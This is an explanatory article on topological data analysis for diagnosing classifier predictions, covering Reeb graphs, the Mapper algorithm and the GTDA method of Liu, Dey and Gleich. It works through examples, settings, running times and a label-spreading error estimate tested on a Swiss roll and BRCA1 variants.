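# Topological data analysis for diagnosing the predictions of deep learning models

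## What is a topological summary of a model's predictions?

Topological data analysis (TDA) is a family of methods that describe a dataset by its shape, including how many separate pieces it has, where they branch, and whether they form loops. It has many uses in biology and medicine, such as analyzing measurements of gene activity. Researchers have also applied it to the predictions of machine-learning models. The result is a graph in which each node represents a small group of inputs that the model treats alike, and an edge joins two groups that overlap. A person can view predictions on thousands or even millions of inputs as one map and find the regions where the predicted classes mix.

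### What a classifier puts out

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one number for each class. The numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and people read them as probabilities, for example 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "fox" and 0.05 for "dog". The class with the highest number is the prediction. For n inputs and m classes, the numbers form a table P with n rows and m columns, where P(i, j) is the probability the model assigns to class j for input i.

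Model uncertainty is one minus the probability of the predicted class, so it is 0.30 for the photograph above. This warning sign is easy to compute but imperfect, because a classifier can assign a probability of 0.99 to a wrong answer.

A deep network computes these probabilities through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces is the input's embedding at that layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the last embedding before the class scores has 2,048 numbers. Embeddings contain more information about the input than the prediction does. For example, a photograph of a black cat on a sofa and a pencil drawing of a cat may both be classified as "cat" with probability 0.95 but have quite different embeddings.

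### What an accuracy score leaves out

Suppose a model classifies 920 of 1,000 test photographs correctly. Its accuracy is 92 per cent whether the 80 errors are scattered over every class or 60 of them are white cats on snow. A confusion matrix, which counts how often the model predicts each class for each true class, would show that the model often mistakes cats for foxes, but it puts all cats in one row and so cannot separate the ones on snow. A heat map of the pixels that mattered most explains the prediction for only one photograph, so someone would have to look through a great many heat maps to notice that snow recurs.

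One can also rank the predictions by a score such as model uncertainty and inspect the top of the list. The usual measure of such a ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random wrong prediction scores higher than a random right one. Suppose two wrong predictions have uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.3, and three right ones have 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong prediction has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

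In *Topological structure of complex predictions*, Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022) object that earlier work on finding errors in deep learning focused on a single list of results, which doesn't show how the errors are related even when the ranking is good. Their method, graph-based topological data analysis (GTDA), is meant to add the relations among the predictions.

### Which inputs are neighbours

Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending but not tearing or gluing. In *Topological Methods in Machine Learning*, Coskunuzer and Akçora (2024) summarise topology for practitioners in one principle, that the topology of a set is the complete information about which points are neighbours. For example, the numbers between 0 and 1 form a line segment under the ordinary distance. If we instead define the distance between any two different numbers as 1, the same set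 becomes infinitely many isolated points.

A dataset has no shape until someone defines how near its points are to each other. For a model's predictions, nearness can be measured between the model's embeddings. The resulting shape reflects how the network represents the data, so two photographs that look alike to a person may be far apart in it.

A nearest-neighbour graph records this nearness. Each data point is a node, linked to the few points whose embeddings are most similar to its own. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Such graphs are very sparse. When Liu and colleagues compared two image classifiers on 1.33 million images, their graph had about 6 million of the nearly 900 billion possible edges.

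A connected component of a graph is a set of nodes that can all be reached from one another along edges, with no edge leading out of the set. Components become informative when we look at only part of the data. If we keep only the photographs with a "cat" probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the edges between them, a graph that was connected may break into several components, each a separate group of photographs that the model is unsure about.

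### Level sets and the Reeb graph

Selecting points by the value of a function and then finding which of them are connected is an old idea in mathematics, and its simplest form is the Reeb graph. Suppose f is the height of the ground on an island with two peaks and a saddle between them. The level set of f at a value c, written f⁻¹(c), is the set of all places with height c, which is a contour line on a map. This contour is one closed curve around the island when c is below the saddle, and two curves, one around each peak, when c is above it. Shrinking each curve to a single point gives the Reeb graph, a Y-shaped line that rises from the shore, forks at the saddle and ends at the two peaks.

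Formally, let f be a continuous function from a space X to the real numbers. Two points x and y of X are equivalent, written x ~ y, if

- f(x) = f(y), and
- x and y belong to the same connected component of the level set f⁻¹(f(x)), that is, to the same unbroken piece of it.

The Reeb graph is the quotient space X/~, the space formed by treating all equivalent points as one. Without the condition on pieces, points would need only equal values to be equivalent, so the two slopes of the island would merge and the Y would collapse into a line from the lowest height to the highest.

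The definition extends to several functions. If f assigns k numbers to each point, two points are equivalent when they agree on all k numbers and lie in the same connected piece of the set where f takes those values. The quotient is then called a Reeb space, because it may not be a graph. On a hollow sphere, for example, if height is the only function, every level set between the poles is a single circle, so the Reeb graph is a line segment. If one horizontal coordinate is added as a second function, at most two points of the sphere share the same pair of values, one at the front and one at the back. These two points are separate pieces of their level set, so nothing merges and the Reeb space is the sphere itself. Reeb spaces matter here because a classifier with m classes supplies m such functions, one probability per class.

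### The Mapper algorithm

A dataset has finitely many points, and a level set in the strict sense is useless on it: hardly any two photographs get a "cat" probability of exactly 0.4731. The Mapper algorithm gets round this by replacing exact values with ranges of values, and connected pieces with clusters. Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson (2007), in *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets*, introduced it as "partial clustering" under the guidance of a function on the data. They called the function a filter. Others call it a lens, and in the case of a classifier it can be the predicted probability of one class. The algorithm has four steps:

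1. Compute the lens value of every data point, and cover the range of values with bins that overlap.
2. For each bin, take the data points whose lens value falls inside it and cluster them as if they were the entire dataset.
3. Draw one node for each cluster.
4. Draw an edge between two nodes whenever their clusters have a data point in common.

An example with eight points shows how it works. The points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and named after compass directions: E, NE, N, NW, W, SW, S, SE. The lens is the x-coordinate, which is 1 at E, about 0.71 at NE and SE, 0 at N and S, about −0.71 at NW and SW, and −1 at W. We use three bins and put two points in the same cluster if they are less than 1 apart or if a chain of steps shorter than 1 connects them. Neighbours on the circle are about 0.77 apart, so they cluster together. Points two places apart are separated by about 1.41,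 so they need the point between them to connect them.

| Bin (range of x) | Points in the bin | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, −0.3] | NW, W, SW | one: {NW, W, SW} |
| [−0.8, 0.8] | NE, N, NW, SW, S, SE | two: {NE, N, NW} and {SW, S, SE} |
| [0.3, 1] | NE, E, SE | one: {NE, E, SE} |

The middle bin contains neither W nor E, so no short steps connect its upper points to its lower ones, and it splits into an upper and a lower node, making four nodes in total. The left node shares NW with the upper node and SW with the lower one. The right node shares NE with the upper node and SE with the lower one. The left and right nodes share no points, and neither do the upper and lower nodes. The four nodes and these four edges form a closed loop, like the circle and its Reeb graph.

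Mapper's output is sensitive to its settings. If the bins in this example did not overlap, no two clusters could share a point, and the output would be four unconnected nodes. If the clustering distance were 1.5 instead of 1, the upper and lower points of the middle bin would merge, and the loop would become a chain of three nodes. Singh and colleagues state that, for a continuous space, a fine enough set of bins recovers the Reeb graph exactly. With a finite sample, the bins can only be so fine, because very narrow ones hold too few points to cluster.

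The bins usually have equal length, and the analyst chooses that length and the fraction by which successive bins overlap. Mapper works with any clustering method. The original implementation used single-linkage clustering, which chains short steps together as in the circle example. Its rule of thumb for choosing the distance was to plot a histogram of the distances at which clusters merge and stop at the first empty gap. Singh and colleagues conceded that this rule can miss sparse clusters when densities differ, and that one can construct data on which it gives the wrong answer.

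The circle example carries over to a model that classifies photographs as cats or dogs. Photographs replace the eight points, embeddings replace positions in the plane, and the probability of "dog" replaces the x-coordinate. Photographs confidently classified as cats end up in nodes at one end of the graph, and those confidently classified as dogs end up at the other. Photographs with probabilities near 0.5 share a bin, but clustering can separate them into different nodes. Blurred pictures may form one node and sharp pictures of an unusual breed another, and the two problems need different remedies. A list sorted by model uncertainty would mix these pictures together. Anything Mapper adds to such a list comes from the clustering and the overlaps, since the list already uses the lens values.

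Using several lenses at once requires bins in several dimensions. For two lenses, Singh and colleagues cover a rectangle of value pairs with smaller overlapping rectangles or hexagons. They tried this on a sphere, with two coordinates as lenses, and used software to confirm that the output had one piece, no loops and one enclosed void, as a hollow sphere should. Because a graph of nodes and edges cannot represent a void, they had to add filled triangles and tetrahedra wherever three or four clusters had a point in common. Each added lens also multiplies the number of bins. Five bins for each of ten classes make almost ten million boxes, most of them empty. GTDA avoids this grid by splitting the data along one lens at a time. Its output, the Reeb network, is a graph that approximates a Reeb space.

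### Where Mapper came from

Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson presented Mapper at a computer graphics symposium, and several of their demonstrations come from that field. They reduced 3D models of camels, cats, elephants and other shapes, each with 4,000 sample points, to graphs that mostly had fewer than 100 nodes. The graph of a horse was a skeleton with branches for its legs, neck and tail. They also sorted shapes into seven classes by matching these graphs. The error rate was about 3 per cent with one way of measuring distances between nodes and about 23 per cent with another.

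Their medical example came from a field where Mapper would later become popular. It used data on 145 people from a 1970s diabetes study, and the lens was an estimate of how densely the data lie around each person. The graph had a dense core and two arms, and the arms corresponded to the adult-onset and juvenile-onset forms of the disease. Earlier researchers had already seen this structure in a three-dimensional projection of the same data, so the example served as a check on the method.

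Four years later, *Topology based data analysis identifies a subgroup of breast cancers* (Nicolau, Levine and Carlsson, 2011) applied Mapper to gene activity in tumours. The lens measured how far a tumour deviates from healthy tissue, as the review *Topological data analysis in biomedicine* explains. One part of the graph contained a group of patients with estrogen-receptor-positive tumours who had all survived without metastasis. Nicolau and colleagues describe the group as "invisible to cluster methods". The survival figure describes only the patients in that dataset, and a group found by exploring a graph needs to be checked on other patients. Science News reported the result together with Carlsson's slogan that "data has shape, and that shape matters". By 2013 Singh and Carlsson had a company, Ayasdi, which InformationWeek's *Ayasdi Analyzes Shape Of Big Data* (2013) profiled as a seller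 of topological tools to business.

Academic use picked up later. Madukpe, Ugoala and Zulkepli (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm*, found few publications up to 2015, a sharp rise in 2019 and a peak in 2024. Some newer work tries to use Mapper itself for prediction. *MAPLE* (2026) notes that Mapper ignores the outcome one wants to predict, and adds a way to choose the bins from the data by balancing bias against variance. *Structured Learning on Mapper Representations* (2026) trains neural networks on Mapper graphs. Diagnosing an existing model instead means using Mapper to build a graph from the model's predictions.

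### Persistent homology, t-SNE and UMAP

Mapper is one of two main techniques in TDA. The other, persistent homology, links data points at ever larger distances and records the distances at which each component, loop or void appears and disappears. Its usual output is a barcode (surveyed in Ghrist 2008, *Barcodes*), which has one bar for each feature. A long bar marks a feature that lasts over a wide range of distances.

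People who work with neural networks are more likely to know t-SNE and UMAP, which turn embeddings into a flat scatter plot. Both adjust the points' positions so that those close together in the original space stay close where possible. t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points in the plane to match those probabilities as closely as possible. UMAP builds a weighted nearest-neighbour graph and optimizes the layout to preserve it. The reader then finds the clusters by eye.

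Flattening an embedding into two dimensions distorts distances. Four points that are all equally far from one another fit into three-dimensional space but not into a plane, and an embedding with 2,048 numbers allows far worse cases. Some nearby points must therefore end up far apart, and some distant points close together. Mapper clusters the data in the original space, before the graph is drawn, and an edge means that two clusters share data points. The drawing is also flat, but a bad layout can only make edges hard to read, not add or remove them. Mapper also compresses the data, whereas t-SNE and UMAP plot one dot per data point.

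The division is not completely strict, because an analyst can use a t-SNE or UMAP coordinate as the lens. Madukpe and colleagues list several studies that did so. The lens determines how points are sorted into bins, so any errors in the t-SNE or UMAP projection carry over into those graphs.

Liu and colleagues compared GTDA with t-SNE and UMAP on four datasets, giving the two plotting methods both the embeddings and the class probabilities. They report that the pictures have much in common. GTDA was 2 to 15 times faster than t-SNE and 2 to 8 times faster than UMAP, with both at their default settings except for the number of output dimensions. Their main argument for GTDA's graph is that it can be used for further computation, such as estimating which predictions are wrong. They compared only pictures and running times, so it is unclear whether a person with a good UMAP plot would have spotted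 the same problems.

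## How is the graph built from a model's class probabilities?

Mapper's grid of bins is poorly suited to classifiers because it can have far more cells than there are data points. For example, Imagenette contains 13,394 photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, such as churches, golf balls and gas pumps. With ten bins for each class probability, the grid has ten billion cells, or roughly 750,000 per photograph.

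The number of usable cells is much smaller, because the ten probabilities of a photograph must add up to 1. With bins of width 0.1 that do not overlap, about 92,000 cells satisfy this condition, or about seven for each photograph. But a good classifier gives most photographs a probability near 1 for one class and near 0 for the rest, which puts them in one of ten cells. The photographs it is unsure about are spread over the other cells, often one to a cell. Mapper then draws ten large nodes and many tiny ones. The tiny nodes contain the uncertain predictions and have almost nothing to link to.

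Liu and colleagues ran into this problem in their trials, where most of their Mapper graphs broke up into tiny components or single points and gave no insight into the predictions. They rejected compressing the class probabilities into a few numbers because the new lenses would no longer correspond to classes. Versions of Mapper whose bins adapt to the density of the data solve the problem in theory, but they did not work for Liu and colleagues, who leave the reason to future research.

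### An ordinary Mapper run on Imagenette

In one Mapper run on Imagenette, Liu and colleagues used the embeddings of a ResNet-50 classifier, reduced to 128 numbers each and scaled to length 1. The lenses were the ten class scores before softmax, the final operation that turns scores into probabilities, because softmax pushes most values close to 0 or 1. Each lens had ten bins with 10 per cent overlap. Within the bins they used density-based clustering, which groups points that have enough other points within a set distance and discards the rest as noise.

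The resulting graph had ten major components, one for each class, and no obvious subgroups. About 28 per cent of the photographs yielded no information because they ended up in very small components or counted as noise.

This is weak evidence against Mapper itself, because the run differed from GTDA in much more than the bins. It used no nearest-neighbour graph and had no step for merging small groups. GTDA also produces many tiny groups at first, but then merges them into larger ones.

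Liu and colleagues also set the clustering distance to 3, but two embeddings of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. If the run followed this description, all photographs in a cell counted as close to one another, so the clustering could only keep a cell whole or discard it as noise. It could not have separated two groups of photographs with similar scores but different appearance. A fairer test would give Mapper the same neighbour graph, connected components and merging steps as GTDA, and change only the bins.

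### The inputs to GTDA

GTDA takes as input a graph G of the data points and a table of lens values, usually the table P of class probabilities.

Some datasets come with a graph, such as a network of products that Amazon customers buy together. For photographs, the analyst has to build one from the embeddings. For Imagenette, Liu and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer to choose among Imagenette's ten classes. The network's last convolutional layer produces 2,048 small grids of numbers for each photograph. The network normally averages each grid to get its embedding, but they took each grid's maximum instead, a technique borrowed from image search.

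They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and kept 128 of them. They rescaled these directions to have equal variance (whitening) and scaled each embedding to length 1. Finally, they linked each photograph to the five others with the highest cosine similarity, which produced a graph with 51,520 edges. Linked photographs are ones in which the network detects similar features, although it computes its predictions from slightly different numbers.

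The choice of lenses is also flexible. For a collection of chest X-rays, Liu and colleagues used a model's scores for 14 diseases as lenses and added two more, for "normal" and "abnormal". To compare two image classifiers, they used the probabilities from both models, which gave 2,000 lenses for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They built the graph in that comparison from only one model's embeddings, so it shows both models' predictions on one model's arrangement of the images.

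### Smoothing and normalisation

GTDA first smooths the lens values over the graph by repeating the step

P(i+1) = (1 − α)P + αD⁻¹A P(i), starting from P(0) = P.

Here A is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every pair of linked data points and a 0 for every other pair. D is a diagonal matrix that contains each point's number of links. Multiplying by D⁻¹A replaces each point's value with the average of its neighbours' values. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the neighbours get.

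Liu and colleagues use α = 0.5 throughout, so each new value is half the point's original value plus half the current average of its neighbours. For example, if a photograph has a "dog" probability of 0.9 and its neighbours all have 0.1, its value after one step is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The neighbours' values change too, so each point's influence spreads one link further per step. The point's original value always makes up at least half of the result, because the formula adds it back at every step.

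Smoothing is meant to avoid sharp jumps between linked points, which would break the graph into disconnected pieces when GTDA cuts it by lens value. However, the smoothed lens no longer equals the model's output. If the model labels one photograph a dog with high confidence and all its neighbours cats, smoothing moves that photograph's lens values towards those of the cats. The photograph will probably end up in a node with them, where its "dog" prediction stands out. This helps people find odd predictions, but the shape of the graph then reflects the neighbours' predictions as well as the photograph's own.

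After smoothing, GTDA rescales each column of the table so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. A class that the model never gives a probability above 0.4 then has the same range as any other, so the next stage does not skip it.

### Splitting the data

The core of GTDA is a loop that cuts groups of data points into smaller groups:

1. Start with the connected components of G as the groups.
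2. In each group, find the lens with the largest spread, which is the difference between its highest and lowest values in that group.
3. Cut this range of values into two halves of equal length, and extend the lower half by a fraction r so that the halves overlap.
4. Take the points in each half with the edges of G between them. Every connected component becomes a new group.
5. Split a new group again if it has more than K points and at least one lens has a spread larger than d. Otherwise the group is finished.

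Suppose eight photographs are linked in a chain, each only to the next. In order, they show two dogs, an animal that could be a dog or a cat, two cats, an animal that could be a cat or a fox, and two foxes. Their "cat" values after smoothing and stretching are 0.05, 0.1, 0.52, 0.9, 1, 0.53, 0.1 and 0. Let K be 4, and let the lower half of the range of values extend upward by a tenth of its length, so the two ranges are [0, 0.55] and [0.5, 1].

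The upper range contains the two cats and both ambiguous pictures, which form one connected group. The lower range contains everything except the two cats. Without them, the chain breaks into two groups, one with the dogs and the dog-like picture and the other with the foxes and the fox-like picture. No group has more than four photographs, so the splitting stops. The cat group shares one ambiguous picture with the dog group and the other with the fox group, so the graph has three nodes and two edges.

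A single cut by "cat" value has separated dogs from foxes, although both have low "cat" values, because the neighbour graph has no links between them. In real data, a few stray links would keep them in one group, at least until a later cut by "dog" or "fox" value.

This procedure avoids the empty cells of Mapper's grid because it divides only groups that contain data. It also separates crowded values better. Suppose 1,000 photographs have "church" values between 0.96 and 1. A grid with ten fixed bins puts them all in the top bin. GTDA recalculates the range for each group, so it can split these photographs at 0.98, then at 0.97 and 0.99, and so on until the groups are small. Each half is smaller than the group it came from, because the lower half excludes the point with the highest value and the upper half excludes the one with the lowest.

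The limit d prevents excessive splitting. If 500 photographs have nearly the same values on every lens, their predictions barely differ, and further cuts would divide them according to noise. Liu and colleagues recommend the limit mainly for data with some very large classes, which GTDA would otherwise split into many unnecessary nodes.

### Merging small groups and linking small components

Splitting leaves many groups with only a few points. GTDA merges each group of at most s₁ points into a neighbouring group. For every edge of G that leads out of the small group, it calculates the distance f between the two endpoints, which is the largest difference between their values on any lens. For smoothed values of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.45, 0.25), the differences are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.15, so f is 0.2. The small group joins the group at the other end of the edge with the smallest f, and the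 process repeats until no small groups remain.

GTDA then draws the Reeb network from these groups by Mapper's rule, joining two groups with an edge if they share a data point. The network may still contain many small components, so GTDA adds an edge from each component with at most s₂ nodes to another component. It selects this edge as before, by finding the edge of G with the smallest f among those leading out of the component. Liu and colleagues compare both steps to Borůvka's algorithm, which finds the set of edges with the smallest total weight that connects a network.

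The finished Reeb network therefore has ordinary edges, which show that two groups overlap, and extra edges, which show only that two groups contain linked data points with fairly similar lens values. Liu and colleagues call the extra edges weaker connections and store them separately because the error estimate uses them. They argue that f roughly measures how much wider a bin would have to be to include the other point, so a slightly larger overlap would have produced the extra edges anyway. This is plausible when f is small, but GTDA sets no upper limit on f, so a small component gets its edge however large the smallest difference is.

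In the drawing, each node is a pie chart. Its size reflects the number of data points in the node, and its slices show their predicted classes. If a node has only one colour, the model predicts the same class for all its points. A node with several colours lies near a boundary between classes. The Kamada–Kawai algorithm, a standard method for laying out graphs, determines where the nodes are placed.

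Even with the extra edges, the network for a large dataset consists of many separate components. The network comparing ResNet-50 with AlexNet, an older image classifier, on 1.33 million images has 63,239 nodes and 59,881 edges. Each edge can reduce the number of components by at most one, so there are at least 3,358 components. The largest has a few hundred nodes, so every component is small enough to draw, but there are too many to take in at a glance. A person still needs a class of interest or a list of suspicious predictions to decide where to look.

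### The settings

The preprint by Liu and colleagues lists eight settings, and the journal version of 2023 counts seven. The preprint suggests these values:

| Setting | What it controls | Suggested value |
|---|---|---|
| K | group size at which splitting stops | 5% of the smallest class |
| d | lens spread at which splitting stops | 0 or 0.001 |
| r | overlap between the two halves | 0.01 |
| s₁ | size up to which a group gets merged | 5 points |
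| s₂ | size up to which a component gets an extra edge | 5 nodes |
| α | weight of the neighbours in smoothing | 0.5 |
| S | number of smoothing steps | 5 or 10 |
| f | distance used in merging | largest difference on any smoothed lens |

Liu and colleagues advise first setting K and d, which determine the number of nodes. The analyst then lowers r until every component is small enough to draw, and finally adjusts s₁ and s₂ to remove tiny nodes and components. The analyst chooses these values by looking at the network, and Liu and colleagues do not settle how to choose them automatically.

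The paper's rule of setting K to 5 per cent of the smallest class is at best a starting point, since its own experiments depart from it. The smallest class in the Amazon data has 548 products, so the rule gives 27, but the paper uses 100. The smallest class in Imagenette has 1,244 photographs, so the rule gives 62, but the paper uses 25.

The list also omits the choices that go into the nearest-neighbour graph. The number of neighbours per point has a similar effect to the distance threshold that Mapper's clustering usually needs, because with more neighbours, fewer groups break into separate components when GTDA cuts them. Liu and colleagues contrast that threshold with connected components, which they describe as a clustering method without parameters, but this is true only once the graph exists. The analyst also chooses which layer supplies the embeddings, how many PCA directions to keep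 and how to measure similarity.

### A worked example, the Swiss roll

Liu and colleagues demonstrate the method on a Swiss roll, a standard test dataset in which the points lie along a rolled-up sheet. They generated 1,000 points with some noise and dropped one of the three coordinates, which leaves a flat spiral. They then divided the points into three equal classes by position along the spiral. Adjacent turns are close together, so points from different classes can be near each other in the plane but far apart along the spiral.

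The graph links each point to its five nearest neighbours. Because of the noise, some of these links connect one turn of the spiral to the next. The model is a graph convolutional network, which classifies each point from its own features and those of the points linked to it. Liu and colleagues trained the network on the labels of 10 per cent of the points and used another 10 per cent for validation. They then used the output of the network's first layer as embeddings, linked each point to the two points with the most similar embeddings, and added these links to the original graph. The combined graph has 3,501 edges.

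The settings were K = 20, d = 0 and r = 0.1, with five smoothing steps. The three lenses, one per class, all run from 0 to 1 on the full dataset because of the normalisation, so they tie for the largest spread. GTDA breaks ties by taking the lowest-numbered lens, so it cut along lens 1 first. This gave two components, an inner and an outer part of the spiral. GTDA then cut each part along the lens on which it had the largest spread, lens 3 for the inner part and lens 2 for the outer, which gave seven components in total. A grid could not have cut the two parts along different lenses, because it applies the same bins to all the data.

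GTDA continued until no component had more than 20 points, which left 247 groups with an average of about four points each, or slightly more if points in overlaps count twice. Since s₁ was 5, the merging step absorbed every group with five points or fewer, so it must have changed a large part of the network. Liu and colleagues show the network before and after merging and argue that the important structures remain, such as the places where classes mix. They write that before merging, the many tiny components and single points prevented any deeper insight.

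They also ran ordinary Mapper on the same data, with five and with ten bins per lens. Both graphs had many isolated nodes. Most of one class fell into a few nodes because the model's probabilities for that class were more skewed than for the others. Three lenses with five bins each make only 125 cells, so the number of cells can't fully explain this failure. The skew is a problem for fixed bins even with few classes. But here too, they ran Mapper without the merging that GTDA needed to produce a readable network.

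### How long it takes

The table gives running times in seconds, which Liu and colleagues measured on a server with 128 processor cores and one A100 graphics card. Preparation includes PCA and, where necessary, building the neighbour graph. VOLO is a newer and more accurate image classifier than ResNet-50. BRCA1 is a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer.

| Dataset | Data points | Lenses | Running the model | Preparation | GTDA |
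|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss roll | 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Amazon products | 39,747 | 10 | 0.17 | 7 | 10 |
| Imagenette | 13,394 | 10 | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet and AlexNet | 1,331,167 | 2,000 | 2,379 | 717 | 26,036 |
| ImageNet, VOLO and ResNet | 1,331,167 | 2,000 | 13,426 | 617 | 18,894 |
| BRCA1 variants | 23,376 | 4 | 18,583 | 21 | 3 |
| Chest X-rays | 112,120 | 16 | 821 | 35 | 26 |

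GTDA can take much longer than inference (running the model on the data), contrary to the claim that it takes only a little longer. For ResNet and AlexNet on ImageNet, GTDA took 26,036 seconds and inference took 2,379, so GTDA took about eleven times as long. For VOLO and ResNet, it took 1.4 times as long as inference. It was faster than inference on Imagenette, the chest X-rays and the BRCA1 variants.

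The comparison depends heavily on the model's speed. The network that scored the BRCA1 variants took more than five hours, which makes three seconds negligible, while the small Amazon model took only a fraction of a second. The absolute times are more useful for planning. GTDA takes seconds on datasets of up to about 100,000 points with a few lenses, and hours on a million points with thousands of lenses.

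These times fit the structure of the algorithm. Finding the connected components takes time proportional to the number of points and edges, and finding the widest lens means going through every lens value in the group. The ImageNet comparison with AlexNet has about 12 times as many points as the chest X-rays and 125 times as many lenses, so it should take about 1,500 times as long. It took about 1,000 times as long. The number of rounds is harder to predict. In the worst case, with L lenses and no overlap, halving the largest spread once takes L rounds of cuts. If large groups remain after many rounds, Liu and colleagues recommend adding lenses that separate their members, or raising d to stop the splitting early.

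### Mapper on graphs before and after GTDA

Two of GTDA's main ideas, using connected components as clusters and using a model's output as the lens, come from earlier work. In 2018 Hajij and colleagues applied Mapper to data that already form a graph and used connected components instead of a clustering algorithm. Their lenses were properties of the graph, such as a node's average distance to all other nodes. These lenses are slow to compute on large graphs and don't use any other information about the nodes.

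*Deep Graph Mapper* (Bodnar, Cangea and Liò, 2020) replaced these lenses with the output of a graph neural network. In one example, the lens is the network's predicted probability that each user in a graph is a spammer. The resulting Mapper graph shows a few large clusters of closely connected spammers and many small clusters of other users. Colouring it by the true labels showed many small nodes that the classifier leaned towards calling spam, although most of their users were not spammers. This already diagnoses a model's errors with Mapper, but it requires the true labels.

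With more than two classes, Deep Graph Mapper runs into the grid problem, so Bodnar and colleagues used t-SNE to compress the class scores into two numbers and used those as lenses. For Cora, a dataset of scientific papers and the citations between them, they covered the plane with nine overlapping cells. They also tried three dimensions and noted that the cells contain fewer nodes as dimensions increase, which makes the level of detail hard to adjust. Because a t-SNE coordinate doesn't correspond to a single class, an analyst can't use it to tell which class's probability separated two groups, as they can with GTDA.

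*Deep Graph Mapper* also proves that Mapper can reproduce spectral clustering, a well-known way to cut a graph into two parts with few edges between them. Spectral clustering divides the nodes of a connected graph by the sign of the Fiedler vector, a function on the nodes that varies as little as possible along edges while still taking both positive and negative values. Mapper produces the same division if its lens is the Fiedler vector and its two bins meet at zero with a very small overlap. GTDA makes the same kind of cut repeatedly, but with class probabilities in place of the Fiedler vector. It therefore cuts where the model's predictions change, whether or not the graph has few edges there. Smoothing reduces the changes in probability along edges, which brings the two kinds of cut closer together.

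The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) introduces GTDA together with Mapper in its background chapter. Newer research on models' embeddings has mostly continued to use Mapper. For example, *Explainable Mapper* (2026) uses mapper graphs to explore the embeddings of language models.

No work published since 2024 seems to reuse, extend or replicate GTDA, although a minor application could easily be missed. Liu and colleagues have put their code and interactive demonstrations online, so lack of access is not the reason. They also suggested several extensions, such as combining graphs from different sources, or drawing two components closer together if a small change in the settings would join them. Nobody appears to have tried these, so the evidence for GTDA still comes almost entirely from Liu and colleagues' own experiments.

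## Can the graph show which predictions are wrong?

Some of the points in a Reeb network are training points, so the analyst knows their true classes. A prediction surrounded by training points of another class is worth checking. On the Swiss roll, for example, Liu and colleagues examined two components and found a group of predictions for one class with no training or validation points of that class nearby. GTDA turns this inspection into a score, the estimated error, which needs only the training labels.

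### Spreading the training labels

The score applies to data points, not nodes, so GTDA first expands the Reeb network into a graph that contains every data point once, even if several nodes share it. This graph keeps an edge of the original graph G if some node contains both endpoints, or if GTDA used the edge to link small components. The expanded graph is therefore G with some edges removed.

GTDA then spreads the training labels through this graph. It starts from a table with a row for each data point and a column for each class. A training point has a 1 in the column of its true class, and every other entry is 0. GTDA applies the formula that smoothed the lenses, again with α = 0.5, for 10 or 20 steps, but now uses neighbours from the expanded graph. It then divides each row by its sum, so that each entry is a class's share of the row. The estimated error of a prediction is one minus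 the share of the predicted class.

Suppose four points form a path A–B–C–D. A is a training point of class 1, D is a training point of class 2, and the model predicts class 2 for both B and C. The table shows each point's values before the division, with class 1 first.

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0) | (0, 0.25) | (0, 0.5) |
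| 2 | (0.625, 0) | (0.125, 0.0625) | (0.0625, 0.125) | (0, 0.625) |

In the first step, B receives half the average of its neighbours' class 1 values, which is 0.5 × (1 + 0)/2 = 0.25. In the second step, it receives 0.5 × (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.125 for class 1 and 0.5 × (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.0625 for class 2. Class 2 makes up a third of B's total, so the estimated error for B is 0.67. For C, class 2 makes up two thirds, so the estimated error is 0.33. With more steps, the two estimates settle at 0.78 and 0.22.

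The model's confidence has no direct effect on the score. B gets 0.67 whether the model gave class 2 a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Model uncertainty does not use the labels of nearby points. The two scores therefore differ mostly in the information they use, and topology is only part of the difference.

The model's probabilities do affect the error estimate indirectly, because they determine where GTDA cuts the graph. If the model confidently puts A in class 1 and B in class 2, a cut may remove the edge between them. Only D's label then reaches B, and B's estimated error drops from 0.67 to 0. This cut removes evidence against B's prediction, but in other cases a cut removes a misleading edge, so it isn't obvious whether the cuts make the estimate better or worse.

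The score also can't be calculated for a point with no training label within 10 or 20 links, because the point's row contains only zeros and can't be converted into shares. This is unlikely when half the data have labels, but it could matter when labels are rare.

### Results on the Swiss roll and BRCA1

On the Swiss roll, the estimated error had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for model uncertainty. It ranked a wrong prediction below a right one in about 5 per cent of pairs, compared with about 13 per cent for model uncertainty. Liu and colleagues attribute the errors in the region they examined to noisy links between turns of the spiral, which misled the graph convolutional network.

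The second test used 23,376 real records of variants in the gene BRCA1. A variant is a change to the gene's DNA, such as the replacement of one letter or the deletion of several. The records come from ClinVar, a public database of medical classifications of variants. A variant has the label "harmful" if at least one current record lists it as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and "non-harmful" otherwise.

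The model has two parts. The first is Enformer, a published neural network that takes 196,608 letters of DNA and predicts 5,313 measurements related to gene activity. Liu and colleagues ran it on the reference and altered sequences, summed the predictions for the four central stretches of 128 letters, and subtracted one result from the other. This gives 5,313 numbers per variant.

The second part is a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the variant is harmful. Its L1 penalty pushes many of its weights to zero. Liu and colleagues trained it on half of the variants and tested it on the other half. Enformer's developers had tested their network with a similar linear model on data from a competition, but Liu and colleagues could not download those data and used ClinVar instead.

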